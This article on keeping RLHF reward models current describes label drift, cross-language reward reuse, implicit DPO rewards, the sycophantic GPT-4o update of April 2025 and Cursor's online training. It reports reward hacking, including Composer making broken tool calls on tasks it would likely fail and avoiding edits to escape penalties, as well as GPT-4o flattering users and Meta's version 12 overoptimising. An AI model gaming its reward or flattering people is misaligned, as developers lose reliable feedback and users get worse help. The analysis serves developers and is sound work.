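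Bai and colleagues collected comparisons from newer models to get labels for high-scoring responses, which were rare in the original data. The final reward model ranked 74% of pairs from the earliest models correctly, but only 67% of pairs from the newest ones, so telling good responses apart was getting harder. To check that the gain from the newer comparisons didn't come from having more data, they trained one policy with about 44,000 early comparisons and another with the same number drawn equally from three stages of the project. People clearly preferred the second policy's responses.

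Updating a reward model with new labels can't fix a badly chosen question to the labelers. For harmlessness, Anthropic asked people to pick the more harmful of two responses. The labels showed what to avoid but gave few examples of how to answer a difficult request well, and early policies recommended therapy whenever a user sounded slightly unhappy. Anthropic partly corrected this by training on more helpfulness prompts, and planned to ask people for the best response in future.

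Meta also collected comparisons in weekly batches for the model it released in 2023, gathering more than a million in total. According to *Llama 2* (2023), a reward model's accuracy can fall quickly on outputs from a new policy, so the team collected comparisons of the latest model's responses before each new round. It also kept older public comparisons of other models' responses, which did no visible harm. The team started each reward model from a version of the chat model, so that both had the same knowledge.

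The policy also needed old data. The third version, trained only on the best responses from the second, got worse at writing rhyming poems. The team solved the problem by adding the best responses from all earlier versions to the training data.

Meta ran six rounds of post-training for Llama 3. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta trained the reward model on all available comparisons, including those from earlier rounds, but used only the latest batches for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model.

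Developers who buy or download comparisons have less control over which responses are compared. *Investigating on RLHF methodology* (2024) warns that a reward model trained on other models' responses can't be expected to judge a new policy's responses well, and cites its team's own failed attempt. Developers also vary in how much they disclose. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of what developers publish, calls Llama 4's model card vague on how Meta selected its data.

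### What a month does to a reward model

Nie and colleagues report how fast a reward model becomes outdated. Meta built 15 versions of its chat model between January 2024 and April 2025 to make conversations more engaging. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in finished conversations that each of four successive reward models predicted correctly. Each model had learned from all batches up to the date in the first column.

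| Trained on data up to | 23 September batch | 18 October batch | 18 November batch | 29 December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 September 2024 | 72.5 | 57.2 | 55.8 | 57.5 |
| 18 October | 71.5 | 72.1 | 55.7 | 55.5 |
| 18 November | 73.2 | 74.3 | 72.5 | 61.9 |
| 29 December | 74.2 | 73.5 | 75.4 | 74.2 |

The September model was 15 points less accurate on a batch dated 25 days later. The retrained model got 72.1% of the new pairs right, so the drop wasn't simply due to the pairs being too close to call. In live chats, where labellers talked to a character and judged each reply, old models scored between 50% and 55% on later batches and retrained ones between 63% and 67%.

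The September model did no worse on the December batch than on the October one. If users' tastes had been changing steadily, its accuracy should have kept falling. Some of the gap may come from peculiarities of each batch, such as which models wrote the responses. A reward model can learn these peculiarities, so its accuracy on its own batch can overstate how well it predicts users' preferences.

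The newest reward model was as accurate on old batches as its predecessors. Nie and colleagues credit this to labelling instructions that hardly changed, which kept old and new comparisons consistent. To test the effect of outdated prompts, they trained the same starting model on conversations from either the latest version or earlier ones. The recent conversations led to 10.6% more engagement per active user. They did not test whether an outdated reward model would have trained a worse policy.

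Meta's work also shows that noisy labels can hide an improvement. Three people judged every pair, and training a reward model raised its accuracy from 66.8% to about 71% on pairs where all three agreed. Its accuracy barely changed from 59% when measured against one randomly chosen person's answers. A developer who checks an old reward model on single labels could easily miss a real difference.

Regular refreshes did not prevent overoptimisation. When Meta trained version 12, its reward model for user conversations scored the new responses above the previous version's 70.7% of the time, compared with 50% to 65% for successful versions. On internal conversations, the win rate was only 43.7%. In the live test, engagement per active user fell by 2.9%, and version 12 had started using far more emojis. Meta now aims for a win rate of about 60% and treats anything above 65% as a warning. That limit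 is based on one bad release out of eight, so it is only a starting point for other developers.

### Rewards that a developer can edit

Meta's approach works while the rules stay the same. When they change, a developer can relabel the affected comparisons or, for some qualities, replace them with a rubric, a written list of criteria that a language model uses to score each response. Suppose the rubric for medical questions gives 3 points for declining to answer. The company can change the policy's goal without relabeling the old pairs by replacing that line with 3 points for a correct answer and 2 for mentioning urgent symptoms.

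OpenAI bases its reward signals partly on how well its models follow the Model Spec, its public description of how they should behave, but does not explain how it measures this. Meta used language models to check responses for preachiness, needless refusals and failures to follow character instructions, and added or dropped checks as the product developed. It used these checks to evaluate the chat model, while the main reward still came from human comparisons.

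After a developer edits the rubric, the judge may still apply it badly. The judge is a learned model, and a policy can learn to exploit its errors. If the developer also keeps an old reward model trained on refusals, the two reward signals will conflict. So after an edit, people should label a small sample under the new rule, and the developer should run a retraining test. A new judge model requires the same checks because it may interpret the same wording differently.

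### Using a reward model in another language

A change of language leaves more of the old labels valid, since a good summary in English is usually still good after translation. *Reuse Your Rewards* makes the strongest case for reuse. In it, Wu, Balashankar and colleagues (2024) trained reward models in one language and used them on policies that wrote in another. The reward models had learned many languages before this training, so they could process responses in languages that their human ratings did not cover.

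For summaries, the researchers trained policies with PPO. People then compared each policy's summaries with those the same model wrote before reinforcement learning. The table shows how often they preferred the trained policy's summaries, and 50% would mean no improvement.

| Language of the reward model | English summaries | Spanish summaries |
|---|---|---|
| English | 61.4% | 65.9% |
| Spanish | 58.7% | 62.7% |
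| German | 64.4% | 64.2% |
| Russian | 61.9% | 60.6% |
| Turkish | 63.3% | 64.9% |
| Vietnamese | 66.2% | 64.7% |

In eight of the ten cross-language cases, the reward model from another language did better than the one in the policy's own language. With 250 summaries per case, each figure has a margin of error of about six points, which is small enough to show a clear improvement over the untrained policy but too large to rank the languages.

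For dialogue, the reward model picked the best of 64 responses. In English, the win rate rose to 71.4% with a Spanish reward model and 67.6% with an English one. In Spanish, it was 56.4% with a Spanish reward model and 52.0% with an English one. Each figure comes from 100 dialogues, too few to show that either reward model helped in Spanish.

Wu and colleagues suggest that a reward model is harder to exploit when it was trained in a different language from the one the policy writes in. An English policy can learn to use English words that an English reward model overrates, but a Spanish policy rarely writes those words. Their evidence for this is slight. A formula based only on which words a summary contained explained 65% of the variation in scores when the languages matched, and 63% when they didn't.

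Accuracy would not have predicted these results. People liked the responses that the Spanish reward model selected, even though it chose the better of two English dialogue responses only 65.4% of the time, slightly less often than a rule based only on length (66.1%).

The policies also changed very little during training, with a KL divergence from their starting point of at most 4.4 on summaries. Longer training might have exposed more errors. All six languages have plenty of training text. The researchers expect reuse to work less well on topics where cultures disagree about what makes a good answer.

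Meta later ran into a failure that tests of this kind can miss. Its chat model often answered Hindi speakers in English, and its reward model was biased towards those answers. Nie and colleagues collected extra comparisons to correct the reward model and retrained the chat model on examples of the problem. On a set of difficult cases, the failure rate fell from 75% to 1.5%. A reward model can't learn that the user's language matters from comparisons between responses in the same language, so developers entering a new market should include some pairs that differ in language.

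### Explicit and implicit reward models

A developer who trains with DPO has no separate reward model to carry over, but can calculate an implicit one from the trained policy π and the model it started from, π₀:

r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))

Here x is the prompt, y the response and β a constant. A response gets a high score if training made it more likely. In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) compared these scores with those of ordinary, explicit reward models. They trained both kinds of reward model on one of three sets of comparisons, then tested them on held-back pairs from the same set and on five other sets. The accuracies below are averages over three language models with 2 or 7 billion parameters.

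| Training data | Explicit, familiar pairs | Explicit, unfamiliar pairs | Implicit, familiar pairs | Implicit, unfamiliar pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 77.7% | 64.0% | 79.0% | 62.0% |
| Anthropic's comparisons | 71.6% | 66.8% | 72.3% | 63.1% |
| UltraFeedback | 80.5% | 67.9% | 78.8% | 65.4% |

The explicit and implicit models were about equally accurate on familiar pairs. On unfamiliar pairs, the explicit models lost about 10 points of accuracy on average and the implicit models about 13. Individual explicit models lost between 3.4 and 14.2 points, and individual implicit models lost between 7.5 and 18.5.

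Lin and colleagues also tested the effects of changing prompts and responses separately. For prompts, they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles. For responses, they kept the prompts the same and had a different language model answer them. The implicit model was less accurate than the explicit one in both tests.

The difference carried over to training. The researchers trained a policy that beat GPT-4's answers 10.1% of the time for two more rounds on new prompts. Labels from the explicit reward model raised its win rate to 13.9%, while labels from the implicit one raised it to 11.1%. This was a single small policy, but the result favours training an explicit reward model for a developer who expects to reuse it. The implicit model did better in a few individual tests, so a developer who already has both has reason to test both on fresh comparisons.

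### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in less than a year. The one it finished rolling out on 25 April 2025 made ChatGPT noticeably sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

OpenAI trains on a weighted mixture of reward signals. One update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes to memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but the company's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

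This can happen without any change in the main signal. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 2 points and a flattering one 1, and the thumbs signal gives them 0 and 1.5. If the thumbs signal has 10% of the weight, the honest answer scores 1.8 and the flattering one 1.05. The flattering answer scores higher once that weight passes 40%, and at 50% it leads by 1.25 to 1.

The update passed most of its tests. Automatic evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were not checking for sycophancy, and no launch test measured it. OpenAI gave the metrics more weight than the testers' impressions and launched the update. It has since called this the wrong decision.

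The user trial counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback OpenAI had just added to the reward, so it wasn't an independent check.

OpenAI changed the model's system prompt late on Sunday 27 April, and on Monday began a rollback to the earlier version that took about 24 hours. The company added sycophancy tests to its launch process and said that problems with personality, reliability or deception could now block a release even when user trials looked good. It also promised to give hands-on testing more weight and, for some updates, to let volunteers try the model before launch.

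Changes in how people used ChatGPT explain part of the sycophancy. OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and not accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. It had also not made personal advice a primary focus, although flattery is far more dangerous when someone asks whether to stop taking a medicine than when they ask for a recipe.

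But the stronger explanation is that the signal was poor from the start. People can reward agreement with a thumbs-up in any year and on any subject, and OpenAI says user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers. Meta found similar problems in its own product, where users tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when the model was thanking them and wishing them good night. A reward model trained on those clicks learned to favour flattery. Users also skipped the button after a useful clarifying question and pressed it after the final answer, so the clicks favoured long replies over questions. Nie and colleagues therefore kept the reward model's predictions out of reinforcement learning and used them only to help choose examples for supervised training.

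OpenAI has not published a test that removes only the thumbs signal, so nobody outside the company can say how much of the damage that signal caused. Refreshing the reward model with newer thumbs-up data would probably not have helped, because that data would have had the same bias.

### Training on live users

Cursor has gone furthest in training on what users do. Its Tab model suggests the next edit as a programmer types, and handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward with a simplified version. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, a suggestion earns on average

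0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the policy should make a suggestion only when p is above 25%. The actual reward also considers the size of the edit and what the user might do next.

Cursor releases each new version of the policy to users, collects their reactions and trains again. Each step takes 1.5 to 2 hours. One resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate, so programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and dismissed fewer.

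The company applies the same idea to Composer, which carries out longer coding tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) reports that a full cycle takes about five hours, including regression tests before release. In a comparison on live users, Composer 1.5's edits were 2.28% more likely to stay in the code, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. These gains are modest for such a large amount of data, and the company gives no margins of error.

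Training on fresh reactions from current users largely removes policy shift, but the policy can still exploit how the company turns those reactions into rewards. Cursor originally discarded examples in which Composer called a tool incorrectly. Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because discarded examples carried no penalty. Cursor fixed this by scoring broken calls as failures. Later, Composer began asking clarifying questions to avoid risky edits, since it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. The share of responses containing an edit fell sharply until the team noticed and changed the reward.

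GitHub had a related problem with its Copilot assistant. It explains in *The road to better completions* that focusing heavily on whether programmers accept suggestions can favour many short, simple ones. The company began to optimise for how many accepted characters programmers keep as well.

A product change creates a different risk, because it can alter what a click means while the reward formula stays the same. Suppose a redesign of the editor makes people accept 10% of unwanted suggestions by accident. If the chance that a programmer wants a suggestion is q, the chance of acceptance becomes q + 0.1(1 − q). This passes 25% once q is about 17%, so the policy would learn to show suggestions that people want only one time in six, and developers couldn't detect the problem from the acceptance data.

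The meaning of a kept edit can also change. Today a programmer usually looks at Composer's work within an hour. Jackson and colleagues expect future agents to work in the background for hours, which would make feedback rarer but clearer, since people would judge a finished result. Until they review it, an edit that is still there after an hour might only mean that nobody has read it.

With a five-hour cycle, four or five versions of the policy could learn from a misread signal in a day. A developer can guard against this by keeping a frozen policy running for comparison, as a studio might do with its old companion. If the frozen policy's acceptance rate jumps on the day of a redesign, training should stop until someone has corrected the reward.
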